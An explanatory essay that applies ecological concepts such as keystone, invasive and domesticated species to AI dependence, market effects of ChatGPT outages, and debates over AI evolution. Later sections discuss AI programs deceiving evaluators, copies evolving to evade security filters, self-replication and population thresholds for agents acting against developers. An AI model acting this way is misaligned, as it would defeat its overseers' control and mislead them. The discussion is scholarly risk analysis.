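Whether the 66 banks are keystones depends on how abundance is measured. Community importance is the proportional change after a removal divided by the share of biomass. If the 66 vanished and nothing took their place, 75% of the payments would go with them. They are about 1.3% of the banks, so by number their score is 0.75/0.013, or about 58, which is a keystone's score. But if abundance means the money a bank moves, they make up 75% of the network, and their score is 0.75/0.75, or 1, which is the score of a dominant species. The 75% fall is only the loss of the banks' own payments, so the hubs would be keystones only if their loss also did a lot of further damage to banks that relied on them. Something like this happened in a model network described in the mathematics magazine Plus, where the collapse of one large bank could have a surprisingly big effect on the others.

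After the financial crisis, Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England and May wrote a 2011 article in *Nature* on the same theme. They argued that banks try to gain stability by becoming more connected and more alike, but that this may have the opposite effect. *How Was the Financial Meltdown of 2008 Like a Collapsing Ecosystem?*, in *Discover*, recounts how banks took on similar high-risk products until their balance sheets began to look the same, so a single kind of loss could hit all of them. In the same issue of *Nature*, the physicist Neil Johnson warned against extrapolating from a simple model to the worldwide financial system. His warning applies at least as well to AI, where nobody has a map of dependencies as complete as the one for Fedwire.

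Late in his life, Paine extended the keystone idea to humans. *Humans as a Hyperkeystone Species* (Worm and Paine, 2016) describes them as a "hyperkeystone", a species that sets off long chains of effects by acting on other keystones. Fur hunters who kill sea otters, for example, change the kelp forest without touching the kelp. An AI supplier could hold a similar position if its customers were hubs. If the 66 big banks all screened payments with the same model, a fault in that model would reach thousands of small banks that had no contract with its maker.

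### Sea otters and a bad update

The case for calling some AI systems keystones starts from how much other companies depend on them. *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* (LeCompte, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google account for nearly 80% of the use of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Many other companies build their products on these three companies' models, often without their own customers knowing.

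Bill Hilf, a former technology executive who chairs the board of the AI research institute Ai2, warned about the loss of keystone AI systems in a 2026 essay for the news site GeekWire. He used the example of the sea otter, which the Aleutian fur trade nearly wiped out in the 18th century. With few otters left to eat them, urchins destroyed the kelp that many fish used as a nursery. Ecologists call such a chain of effects a trophic cascade.

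In Hilf's version, however, the otters are staff whose judgement, correction and restraint never appeared on any workflow diagram, and companies are replacing them faster than they can find out what depended on their work. Human judgement is the keystone, and AI, or the manager who buys it, is the fur trade. Hilf expects AI to be better than the staff at screening, scoring and forecasting, so he fears damage from the speed of the removal rather than from poor software. He doesn't say what the urchins are. They might be the odd cases that a scoring system scores wrongly but with high confidence, and that an experienced clerk used to catch.

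Elsewhere in the essay he does describe technology whose failure causes other things to fail. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million machines, including those of airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency call centres, at a cost of $5.4 billion. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but recovery took days, much as May and colleagues would have expected. Southwest Airlines was largely unaffected because it didn't use CrowdStrike's software. Hilf concludes that a company whose important functions all depend on one model, one provider or one training pipeline has built "a future outage".

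The CrowdStrike crash is good evidence of what a shared fault can do, but not of how badly airlines need CrowdStrike, because the software was still in place when it crashed the machines. The crash resembles the effect of a keystone in that it hit 8.5 million machines, a small part of the world's computers, and caused losses far beyond them. Southwest, the closest equivalent to a site without the species, kept flying.

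Hilf's remedy, a deliberate removal experiment, would produce better evidence. Before a model enters a critical system, he wants its operator to prove that everything around it can still function without it. The tests would be compulsory, like bank stress tests.

### Four weeks without ChatGPT

Italy unintentionally created a removal experiment when its data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns on 1 April 2023. The block lasted until late April, when ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, had responded to those concerns. In the ecological analogy, Italy corresponds to the stretch of rock cleared of a keystone species, and other European countries correspond to the comparison site. Software developers' activity could be measured on GitHub, where they store and share code, because the website keeps a public, time-stamped record of what its users do.

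Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, had a first result before the ban ended. They compared developers in Italy with developers in Austria and France, more than 8,000 in all, using difference-in-differences. This method subtracts the change in the other countries after the ban began from the change in Italy over the same days, which removes anything common to all three. Among developers who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a release (a finished version of a program that others can download) on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points from an average of 2.4%, or by about half. The fall lasted two business days. Kreitmeir and Raschky found no significant difference over the next three, although the ban was still in force. Broader measures of activity did not change significantly even in the first two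 days.

Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison, and looked at the four working days before the ban and the four after it. Overall output did not change detectably. The chance that an Italian user did productive work on GitHub on a given day rose by 0.6 percentage points from an average of 23%, but the estimate is consistent with anything from a relative fall of about 4% to a rise of about 9%. Italian users did close fewer issues, which are the bug reports and requests attached to a project. Users with newer accounts became about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two business days after the ban, and projects accepted more of their changes. The gain shrank over the following days. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that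 the ChatGPT of early 2023 often gave wrong answers that beginners couldn't spot, though they allow that it may simply have distracted them.

*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) covered a longer period and had different results. It followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week ban to four weeks after it. Productivity, measured by new projects, saved changes and proposals to merge code, fell by 6.4% during the ban, and developers' uptake of new programming languages fell by 8.4%. When ChatGPT came back, knowledge-sharing activities, such as reviewing other people's code, rose by 9.6%. The study found that novices gained the most productivity from ChatGPT, whereas Kreitmeir and Raschky had found that beginners did better without it.

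The studies disagree partly because they cover different lengths of time. In four days a developer can finish work that was already under way, and a beginner may do better without an assistant that was misleading them. Harms such as slower learning take longer to appear. Bonabi and colleagues therefore give the better estimate of the effect of a month without ChatGPT, although a longer window also gives unrelated events in Italy more time to affect the result. Both studies cover only public projects. The early figure of 50% is not a sound basis for any claim about dependence, since it concerns one rare event over two days and Kreitmeir and Raschky have superseded it.

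A fall of about 6% is much smaller than the collapse of a community, but the removal was incomplete. Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, kept working in Italy, as did the rival chatbots Claude and Bard. Searches for VPNs, which can hide a user's country, jumped within days. Paine would have learned less at Mukkaw Bay if other species of sea star had stayed on the rock and *Pisaster* had kept climbing back. Bonabi and colleagues checked for such switching by users and judged it unlikely to have changed their results much.

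The ban also affected the stock market. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found that the shares of Italian firms more exposed to generative AI underperformed those of less exposed firms by about 9% during the ban, with a larger effect on small and newly established firms. This measures what investors expected the firms to lose, which may differ greatly from what they did lose. According to *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025), analysts' forecasts became less accurate and bid–ask spreads widened, meaning a larger gap between the prices at which a trader can buy and sell a share. Wider spreads are the kind of indirect effect that removing a keystone would have, because they raise costs for everyone who trades the shares, including people who have never used a chatbot.

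### Outages in trading hours

Outages are much shorter than the Italian ban, but in some ways they are a better test of what removal does. They come without warning and happen many times, and researchers can compare the same stocks on outage days and ordinary days.

Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, studied American shares during eight major ChatGPT outages between February and August 2023, which lasted from about 18 minutes to four hours. Chong, in *Generative AI and the stock market*, reports that trading volume fell by roughly 10% from its average level, starting only about half an hour after ChatGPT went down. The delay suggests that investors were using the chatbot to digest information rather than to place orders. Volume fell more for companies with fresh news and for those with more of their shares held by institutions that trade often.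 Prices also moved less in response to trades, which Cheng, Lin and Zhao read as a sign of a drop in informed trading. Over the longer run, they found that trading with AI's help made prices more informative.

*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) examines private investors' trading during 21 full ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024, using data on 2,340 stocks. It compares each five-minute interval of an outage with the same five minutes on the previous five trading days. Private investors' trading volume fell by 5.6% during outages, but most people would call the other changes improvements. Spreads narrowed slightly, volatility fell by 9%, investors' opinions about the same stock diverged more, and stocks moved together less. A single common factor explained 17% of the variation in the stocks' five-minute returns in ordinary periods and 11.4% during outages. He concludes that ChatGPT works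 as a "belief homogenizer", giving many people similar views at the same moment, so that mistakes which would once have cancelled out add up instead.

Spreads widened when Italy lost access to ChatGPT but narrowed when America did. Both findings could be right, since the Italian ban deprived professional analysts of a tool for weeks, while the outages He studied stopped a crowd of private investors from trading in step for a few hours. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* offers a more general explanation, a model in which AI adds both information and errors that traders share. As more traders adopt it, the market first becomes more efficient and then less so. The paper also reports that prices absorbed information more slowly during outages, which suggests that the added information still outweighed the shared errors at the time. As on Paine's shore, whether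 the effect of a removal is positive or negative depends on which trait someone measures.

The study lists several limits of its evidence. Its data do not show what investors asked ChatGPT or which accounts used it, and if some investors switched to other AI tools, the outages understate the effect of AI as a whole. An outage that lasts hours also can't show slow changes, such as skills people have lost or competitors that expand to fill the gap. And these outages date from 2023 and 2024, when fewer people relied on AI, and for fewer tasks.

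### Measuring influence without a removal

A firm's influence over people can be large even if its service never fails. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure of how far a firm can change its users' behaviour by changing its algorithm. "Performative" refers to predictions that alter what they predict. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of the field, gives the example of a service whose traffic forecasts influence traffic. The definition of performative power (P) is:

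P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) × Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

U is the set of people who deal with the firm, and the sum runs over each person u in that set. z(u) is what that person does now, such as how many hours they spend watching videos, and z_f(u) is what they would do if the firm took action f, such as switching to a new recommendation algorithm. dist measures the difference between the two, E averages over chance, and dividing by |U|, the number of people, gives the average change per person. F is the set of actions open to the firm, and "sup" is the largest average change that any of them could produce.

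Suppose a video site has ten viewers who each watch two hours a day. Under a new algorithm, five would watch three hours and five would watch one. If no other available action would change their viewing more, the site's performative power is one hour, because each person's viewing time changes by an hour, even though total viewing stays the same.

*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) applies the idea to a legal case against Google. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for pushing rival price-comparison services down its search results while giving its own service a prominent box, and the EU's highest court upheld the ruling in 2024. To measure how much traffic such a change can divert, the researchers wrote a browser extension that rearranged search results on participants' screens. For each search, it randomly chose whether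 to leave the page alone or swap the top result with the second or third, sometimes also adding advertisements or shopping boxes. More than 80 people used it over five months and made about 57,000 searches.

Moving Google's top result down one place reduced its clicks by 42%, and moving it down two places reduced them by more than half. Moving it down and adding advertisements or shopping boxes reduced them by 66%. Ranking had an even larger effect on Bing, but participants used Bing so little that the estimate is rough. The eighty-odd participants are a narrow sample of Google users, but the random assignment provides convincing evidence of cause and effect among them.

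These percentages are relative to the top result's normal clicks, but the formula needs the absolute change. If people click the top result in 40% of searches (an assumed figure), losing 42% of those clicks lowers the rate to about 23%, a change of about 0.17 per search. Google's performative power over clicks is then at least about 0.17, and probably more, since it could change much else about the page. A similar extension could measure a chatbot's influence by varying which product its answers name first.

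Performative power and community importance both compare what happens with what would happen after an intervention. They differ on nearly everything else.

| | Community importance | Performative power |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | The species disappears | The firm changes its algorithm |
| Outcome | One trait of the whole community, such as its number of species | What each participant does |
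| Opposite changes | Can cancel out | Add up |
| Sign | Positive or negative | Never negative |
| Choice of intervention | The one removal | The most powerful action available |
| Abundance | Divides the effect by it | Leaves it out |

The last row matters most for keystones. Hardt and colleagues average over the people who deal with a firm, so a hobby forum that shapes the habits of its 200 members could outscore a search engine. To turn performative power into a test for keystones, someone would have to average over the whole community, including people who never use the system, and then divide by the system's abundance. But performative power does capture something ecologists seldom have to consider, which is that a firm, unlike a sea star, can switch to a different algorithm. A system that its users would hardly miss during a one-day outage may still be able to send them somewhere new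 the day after.

### Too common to be a keystone

The best-known AI systems are hard to classify as keystones because they are so widely used. By the middle of 2025 ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, roughly a tenth of the world's adults, and in April of that year it drew 77% of the traffic to the 60 leading generative AI tools, according to figures that He cites. OpenAI has since passed a billion weekly users. A system this common looks more like a dominant species, such as a forest tree, than a keystone such as the sea star.

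Whether a calculation supports the keystone view depends on what replaces biomass, as with the banks. The 10% fall in trading volume during the 2023 outages can serve as the effect of removal, and the later figures as rough stand-ins for p, the share of total abundance.

- If p is ChatGPT's share of generative AI traffic, the score is 0.10/0.77, or about 0.13.
- If p is its share of the world's adults, the score is 0.10/0.10, or 1.
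- If p is its share of what investors spend on research, and that share is half of one percent (an assumption), the score is 0.10/0.005, or 20.

Depending on how abundance is measured, ChatGPT's effect is smaller than its abundance suggests, in proportion to it, or twenty times larger. Money seems the wrong measure, although it would make ChatGPT a keystone because a subscription costs little next to an analyst's salary. Ecologists divide by abundance to find effects that someone who had counted the members of the community wouldn't expect. Anyone who knew that a large share of investors consulted ChatGPT every day would expect trading to dip without it. How much of an activity passes through a system is a closer equivalent to biomass, and by that measure the big general chatbots are dominants.

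Dominant AI systems are still important, since losing a dominant species can wreck a community. But the keystone label affects where people look for trouble, because everyone already watches the dominant systems. Real keystones among AI systems would be obscure ones that do a small job on which much else depends. A model that checks identity documents might spend only a few seconds on each new bank customer. If most banks in a country used the same model and it stopped, those banks could not open new accounts. Such a system might never appear in a ranking of AI tools by traffic.

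Obscurity alone doesn't make a system a keystone. Nearly every program is a tiny part of the world's software, so Cottee-Jones and Whittaker's objection to the keystone formula applies here too. Most obscure systems would fail the second condition, a large total effect.

### Whether rivals can fill the gap

An AI system is no keystone if rivals can do its job, and the leading chatbots have several rivals. Economic theory suggests that they make a difference. Hardt and colleagues worked out one simple market in which a firm accepts or rejects people, and people change something about themselves in order to be accepted, as loan applicants might. A single firm's performative power then has an upper limit:

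P ≤ 2LΔγ

Here Δγ is how much better off people are with the firm than with their best alternative, and L converts the effort people will make into units of behaviour. If the alternative is just as good, Δγ is zero and the firm can't change anyone's behaviour. When two firms offer perfect substitutes, each firm's performative power also falls to zero at equilibrium. Competition has already pushed both to the most lenient rule they can use without a loss, and a stricter rule would only send people to the other firm. If the firms collude, their separate powers add up to a monopolist's.

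Actual models are not perfect substitutes. Cheng, Hu and Li (2026) used six leading models to judge the sentiment of news headlines and predict stock returns from them. The models disagreed substantially because of systematic differences in their causal reasoning. An investor who loses one model and turns to another will therefore get a somewhat different opinion. During an outage, that is usually much better than no opinion, so rival models still provide functional redundancy.

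Redundancy against mistakes is harder to get, because it requires rival systems that go wrong in different cases. Suppose a company has three AI agents check every invoice and goes with the majority. Each agent is wrong about one invoice in ten. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 2.8% of the time. If all three run on the same model and make the same errors, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and the second and third agents only add cost. Hilf describes such a set-up as a single dependency.

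Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that sharing a system can do harm even when it is the most accurate one available and never breaks down. In their model, hiring firms can rank applicants with a common algorithm or with their own less accurate judgement. Each firm may do better by choosing the algorithm, but the firms together may end up with worse hires than if each had used its own judgement, because a good applicant whom the algorithm underrates is underrated everywhere. Banks before 2008 were in a similar position, because each made a choice that looked safe on its own.

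Elliot Kim and colleagues tested more than 350 language models for *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among three wrong answers. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. This fits with the disagreement that Cheng, Hu and Li found, since models that were both wrong still gave different answers 40% of the time. But buying from three suppliers protects a company less than it would if the models' errors were independent, and better models may not bring more protection.

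He's outage results suggest that opinions are already correlated in markets where many people consult one model, but they cover only ChatGPT and can't show whether several rival models would make opinions more varied again. Runjing Lu, Yongxin Xu and Luka Vulicevic study outages across several providers. According to LeCompte, they track how share prices respond to news between March 2023 and November 2025, and compare days when only one of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini was down with days when more than one was. If rivals provide redundancy, prices should respond to news almost normally when one provider fails and differently when several fail at once. If a single failure has nearly as large an effect as several, investors are not switching to the models that still work.

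## The view that AI is more like an invasive or a domesticated species

A keystone species usually has a long history with its neighbours. On Paine's shore, mussels survive beside *Pisaster* partly because they can live higher up the rock, where the sea star seldom feeds, and some of the snails it hunts flee at its touch. AI systems have no long history with schools, firms and courts. ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022 and has spread very quickly since. Some writers therefore compare AI with an invasive species, which is newly brought into a community, spreads there and does harm. Others compare it with a domesticated species, because people decide which systems to build and copy.

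An invasive species can also be an ecosystem engineer. In 1946 the Argentine government released a small group of North American beavers on Tierra del Fuego, at the southern end of South America, to start a fur trade, and they spread to the surrounding islands. In a 2007 paper, the ecologists Christopher Anderson and Amy Rosemond compared beaver ponds with untouched forested stretches in four streams of Chile's Cape Horn reserve. The ponds had about half as many kinds of insects and other small stream-bed animals, but those animals were three to five times as productive. Just downstream of the dams, animal life was much the same as in the untouched stretches.

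Beavers build the same way in Canada as in Tierra del Fuego, but the trees respond differently. Many of Canada's willows and aspens grow back from the stump after a beaver fells them. Most of Tierra del Fuego's southern beeches do not, so a felled or flooded forest there may stay open for decades. The counterpart in AI would be a practice that worked only because nothing like a chatbot existed. For example, a take-home essay used to show that a pupil had read the book, and schools were unprepared when software became able to write one.

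Novelty alone doesn't make a species invasive, since most introduced species never spread far. AI is also less foreign to its surroundings than the beavers, whose traits had evolved elsewhere, because language models learn from human writing and firms adjust them to please human customers. So whether AI is more like an invasive or a domesticated species depends on what makes AI systems spread and who controls that spread.

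### Whether natural selection applies

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that AI will escape its makers' intentions. He starts from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, none of which requires genes: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must propagate faster than others.

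Hendrycks thinks AI agents will meet all three conditions. Different users want different agents, developers build new agents from the code, data or behaviour of old ones, and firms copy whatever works best. He adds that new agents can resemble old ones without reproduction, just as an idea can pass from teacher to pupil without anyone copying it exactly.

Hendrycks then argues that selection will favour selfishness, meaning behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. Suppose one firm tells its sales agent never to break the law, and a rival tells its agent not to get caught breaking the law. The rival's agent has all the law-abiding agent's options plus illegal ones, so it tends to sell more and other firms copy it. Firms that keep checking their agents' work lose ground to firms that stopped after a year without errors.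 Evolution also produces kindness towards relatives and towards partners who can return a favour, but he doubts that either kind would protect humans from AI systems that no longer needed them.

Hendrycks supports the step from biology to AI with the Price equation, which describes how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next. In the form that Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, gives, it is:

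change in z̄ = Cov(f/f̄, z) + Σ x_sel × (z′ − z)

Here z is a trait, such as selfishness, and z̄ is its average in the population. The number of copies a type leaves is f, and the average of f is f̄. The covariance, Cov, is positive when types with more of the trait leave more copies. The sum covers changes between parent and offspring, where z′ is the average trait among a type's offspring and x_sel is the type's share of the population after selection.

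Suppose that half of all agents are docile (z = 0), half are selfish (z = 1), and offspring match their parents. If users make three copies of each docile agent and one of each selfish agent, average selfishness falls from 0.5 to 0.25. With the numbers reversed, it rises to 0.75. Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection hold in both cases. Hendrycks's conclusion therefore also requires that selfish agents leave more copies, which depends on who does the copying and why.

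### The case for domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich say that Hendrycks starts with a definition of natural selection broad enough to include dog breeding, but ends with a conclusion that holds only for blind selection. Dogs meet the broad definition because they vary, inherit traits, and leave different numbers of offspring. But many breeds became meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding.

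Boudry and Friederich use control of reproduction as the test for domestication. Most house cats choose their own mates, so their domestication is incomplete at best. AI systems meet the test more easily than cats do, because humans decide which of them to develop, release and withdraw. GPT-5, for example, did not arise from varied copies of GPT-4 competing in the wild. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) takes the same view, and argues that selection for usefulness makes AI systems submissive, even sycophantic, rather than domineering.

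Hendrycks could reply that nobody controls a market. Boudry and Friederich answer that competition favours whatever customers and regulators reward. Airlines compete hard, and flying became much safer because a crash can ruin an airline. They concede that AI is harder to regulate than a reactor, since it has far more uses and far more ways to go wrong. They also warn that domesticated AI is not necessarily safe, because an army could breed AI systems to kill, just as people have bred dogs to fight.

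Biologists don't agree on what domestication is. Spengler and Oliveira (2026) largely accept the criticism that their definition removes the distinction between domesticated species and synanthropic ones, such as rats and pigeons, which live alongside people. Defining domestication by human control of reproduction keeps that distinction. The dispute over AI depends on it, because a rat also lives off human society, though nobody chose it.

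The weakest part of the domestication case is that a breeder who judges animals by appearance can be fooled. Boudry and Friederich considered the objection that an AI system might hide its selfishness to pass selection. They replied that the objection is circular, because such a system would have to be selfish already. Harris uses a model to show that the system need not be selfish already. AI programs in the model design their successors, while humans decide how much computing power each line of programs gets. Harris proves that if humans reward apparent usefulness, so that real ability and deception each add to a program's share of computing power, evolution selects for both.

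For example, suppose program A does work worth 7 points and reports it accurately. Program B does work worth 6, but its persuasive reports lead evaluators to add 2, for a score of 8. B's line gets more computing power, although B has no drive to survive. Harris's proof assumes that the share of computing power has an upper limit and that every program has some minimum chance of starting a line identical to itself. He suggests allocating computing power by objective tests rather than human judgement. That would help with tasks such as writing fast code, but many things people want from AI, including honesty, have no objective test.

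*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) asks whether human control favours real alignment or only the appearance of it during evaluation, and whether alignment would last if AI systems began to replicate without human decisions.

### Breeders, ecosystems and escape

In April 2026 the virus biologist Viktor Müller, the AI researcher Luc Steels and the evolutionary theorist Eörs Szathmáry joined the dispute with *Evolvable AI*, a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). They call AI evolvable when its components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution, according to the abstract reprinted by The Living Library. Such evolution requires multiplication, heredity, variability and selection, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*. As of April, AI systems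 had not crossed two thresholds, because people still maintained them and deployment rules still stopped their evolution from continuing without limit.

Like Boudry and Friederich, Müller and his co-authors separate two situations. In a "breeder" scenario, humans set the goals and control reproduction. In an "ecosystem" scenario, whatever copies itself best becomes common. Their example of the latter is Tierra, a program from more than thirty years ago in which small self-copying programs competed for memory and processing time. Without anyone programming them to, parasites evolved that saved effort by using their hosts' copying code, the hosts evolved resistance, and then parasites of the parasites appeared. AI systems could evolve much faster than organisms because they can pass on what they have learned and borrow working code instead of relying on chance mutations.

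Müller and his co-authors argue that the history of farming offers little reassurance about controlling AI. People have bred cows for milk and sheep for wool, and neither trait helps an animal outwit a farmer. Developers, by contrast, select AI systems for cognitive ability, and human control of animals depends on humans having more of it. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that superior intelligence isn't necessary for manipulation, since the rabies virus manipulates mammals without having a brain.

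They also argue that any imperfect control of reproduction selects for escape, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose that 10,000 unauthorised copies of a program are running, and that a security filter removes 99% of them on each sweep, but ten copies have a quirk that lets them slip past half the time. The first sweep leaves about 100 ordinary copies and 5 quirky ones. If the survivors multiply back to 10,000 between sweeps, the quirky share rises from about 5% after the first sweep to about 71% after the second and over 99% after the third. A filter that caught only 60% of ordinary copies would give the quirky ones little advantage, and a perfect filter would leave nothing to multiply. Selection for escape is therefore strongest when control is very good but incomplete.

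This is why Müller and his co-authors want humans to have complete, centralised control over AI reproduction. This part of the paper also best fits the label "invasive species", which TechRadar used in its headline about the study. But the survivors in the example copy themselves. If a firm makes all the copies instead, a quirk that gets past the filter spreads only if the firm likes the results.

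The paper suggests that AI may bring a major evolutionary transition, comparable to the origin of many-celled life. The evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks, in Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), thinks it is too early to say so, because growing complexity and new kinds of cooperation also occur in ordinary evolution.

### Boudry's comment and the reply

Boudry answered with a comment in PNAS, *Domesticated, not feral*, which condenses his longer essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* The essay argues partly from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that Müller and his co-authors had described as moving towards the ecosystem scenario. The system keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, has a language model write a new version and tests the result. Boudry considers this breeding because humans chose the coding problems used as tests, and success on them largely determines which agents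 have offspring.

Müller and his co-authors objected that anyone can copy and modify models whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) are public, so nobody is in charge of breeding. Boudry replies that nobody was in charge of dog breeding either. Thousands of people with different tastes chose their own dogs, which produced many kinds of dog. If a criminal breeds AI systems for fraud, the harm comes from the criminal's aims, not from blind evolution.

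Boudry also notes that chess programs have become far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control. The comparison is weak, because nothing a chess program learns would help it evade an operator, while a general agent's skills at planning, persuasion and programming might. But the example does show that ability and the drive to dominate are separate, and Boudry's argument rests mainly on that.

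In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered that even careful breeding can go wrong. Evaluators can judge a complex system only by its behaviour, and tests may not reveal a rare catastrophic failure. They pointed to experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting. They wrote that these copies were not products of evolution, but that the systems' ability to copy themselves makes a move to the ecosystem scenario possible. They also invoked the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full certainty is no reason to delay protection against serious and irreversible harm.

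Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, was not persuaded, since breeders judged dogs by their looks and behaviour for thousands of years without understanding genes. He thinks the precautionary principle ignores the harm of forgoing a technology, as when opposition to genetically modified rice left children without vitamin A. He also argues that language models only appear to deceive. A moth's false eyespots count as deception because the moths that have them leave more descendants, whereas a chatbot's future copies don't depend on whether it fooled its user. That claim is too strong. If users prefer a chatbot that flatters or misleads them, and its developer trains the next version on their ratings, then misleading users successfully does affect what the developer copies, as in Harris's model.

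### Feral AI

Both sides think that AI systems could become dangerous if they reproduced without supervision, with variation and competition. A domesticated organism that returns to reproducing this way has gone feral. Both sides also think that trying to eradicate feral AI would select for strains that are harder to eradicate, and both support a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Boudry even finds it plausible that some AI will go feral one day, by accident or malice.

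They disagree about how close this is and how bad it would be. Szathmáry has warned that evolvable AI might replace or dominate humans. Boudry expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has run for decades without a catastrophe. He also notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction.

That reassurance, however, comes mostly from species with a long shared history. Newcomers have a worse record. The brown tree snake reached Guam by accident around the end of the Second World War and wiped out most of the island's native forest birds, which had evolved without such a predator. Boudry mentions that early humans drove many large animals to extinction, but replies that feral AI would face domesticated AI as well as humans. The lack of shared history therefore matters more for how much damage feral AI could do than for whether AI goes feral.

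Animals that go feral keep some domesticated traits. A reader commenting on Boudry's essay pointed out that feral dogs still wag their tails, because they descend from animals that people bred, and suggested that feral AI might likewise keep some of its trained docility. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feral animals and plants, reports that domestication can leave organisms less able to thrive in nature, but that many have thrived there. How long AI would keep its trained docility depends on whether docility helps or hinders its spread.

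### A population threshold

A population can also start growing rapidly without evolving. In *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026), Erin Crawley and Hidenori Tanaka model this possibility for AI agents acting against their developers' wishes. They count the population in units, defined as active AI systems that can take part in adding further units. A controlling agent and its subagents count as one unit if they act as one system, and a copied file that isn't running doesn't count.

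If N is the number of units, the population changes according to:

τ × dN/dt = N × [κ × p(N) − μ]

In each period of length τ, the units make one joint attempt to increase their number, which succeeds with probability p(N). A success adds κ new units for every existing one. Whether or not the attempt succeeds, the population loses a fraction μ of its units, for example because someone shuts them down. The population grows when p(N) is above μ/κ, which Crawley and Tanaka call the critical probability, p_crit.

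If the units worked separately, each unit's chance of success would stay the same however many others there were. The population would then grow or shrink at a fixed rate, and its size would make no difference to its direction. Crawley and Tanaka assume instead that units share what they find, so that larger groups succeed more often:

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref) × (N/N_ref)^(−β)

Here p_ref is the success rate of a group of known size, N_ref, and β measures the gain from collaboration. Setting p(N) equal to p_crit gives the size at which gains balance losses:

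N_crit = N_ref × [(1 − p_ref)/(1 − p_crit)]^(1/β)

In the main example, a group of 16 succeeds 10% of the time, the critical probability is 20%, and β is 0.035, which puts the threshold at about 463 units. If μ is 0.1 and κ is 0.5, which gives the same critical probability, a group of 16 gains 0.8 units per period on average and loses 1.6, so it shrinks. A group of 1,000 of the same agents succeeds about 22% of the time, gains about 111 units and loses 100, so it grows.

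Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Clyde Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. It also helps explain why many introductions of foreign species fail, since the first arrivals are often too few.

Crawley and Tanaka did not measure a threshold in any real population. They based their curve for p(N) on other researchers' findings, from different tasks, that success rates rise roughly with the logarithm of computing effort or of the number of agents (up to 1,024 in one case). The threshold is very sensitive to β. In the example, it would be about 86 if β were 0.07 and about 13,400 if β were 0.0175.

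The model also holds the loss rate μ constant, although a larger population might be easier to notice, and it treats resources as unlimited. Crawley and Tanaka list both as assumptions to relax. Their practical conclusion, that a safety test on 16 agents can't show what 10,000 would do, still holds despite these doubts. OpenAI has already run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem. Crawley and Tanaka propose increasing the number of agents gradually, in controlled settings, and measuring how success rates change.

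Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026) also draw on theoretical ecology in *The Ecology of AI Risk*, published by the research institute RAND. They derive three indicators of AI risk from models of populations and ecosystems.

### What the organism is

Crawley and Tanaka had to decide what to count before they could write an equation. Much of the dispute over breeding and ecosystems comes from writers counting different things. An imaginary firm, Alder, sells an assistant app called Wren. In March Alder trains a model, Wren 2, and publishes its weights. A hospital downloads them and trains its copy further on medical notes. In September Alder finishes Wren 3, which has new weights but was trained partly on text Wren 2 generated. Alder moves the app to Wren 3 and deletes Wren 2 from its own servers.

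| If the organism is | Birth | Death | Inheritance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A running copy | A user opens a chat | The user closes it | The same weights as every other copy, plus any saved notes |
| A set of weights | Alder finishes training | Someone deletes the last copy | Nearly everything for the hospital's version, some habits for Wren 3 |
| The Wren family | Alder releases the first Wren | Alder and everyone else stop making versions | Data, designs and methods that developers reuse |
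| The app | Alder launches it | Alder closes it | None, since one app changes in place |
| The firm | Its founders register it | It closes or a rival absorbs it | Routines and know-how that staff take to new firms |

In September, then, the app changes but doesn't die. Wren 2's weights don't die either, because the hospital still has them, and the family gains a member. Many running copies of Wren 2 die, as they had every day since March.

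Whether Wren is domesticated also depends on the row of the table. Alder fully controls the app, but it lost control of the weights when it published them, and the hospital became a breeder too. So Müller and his co-authors can be right that nobody controls the copying of public weights, while Boudry is right that people choose every release.

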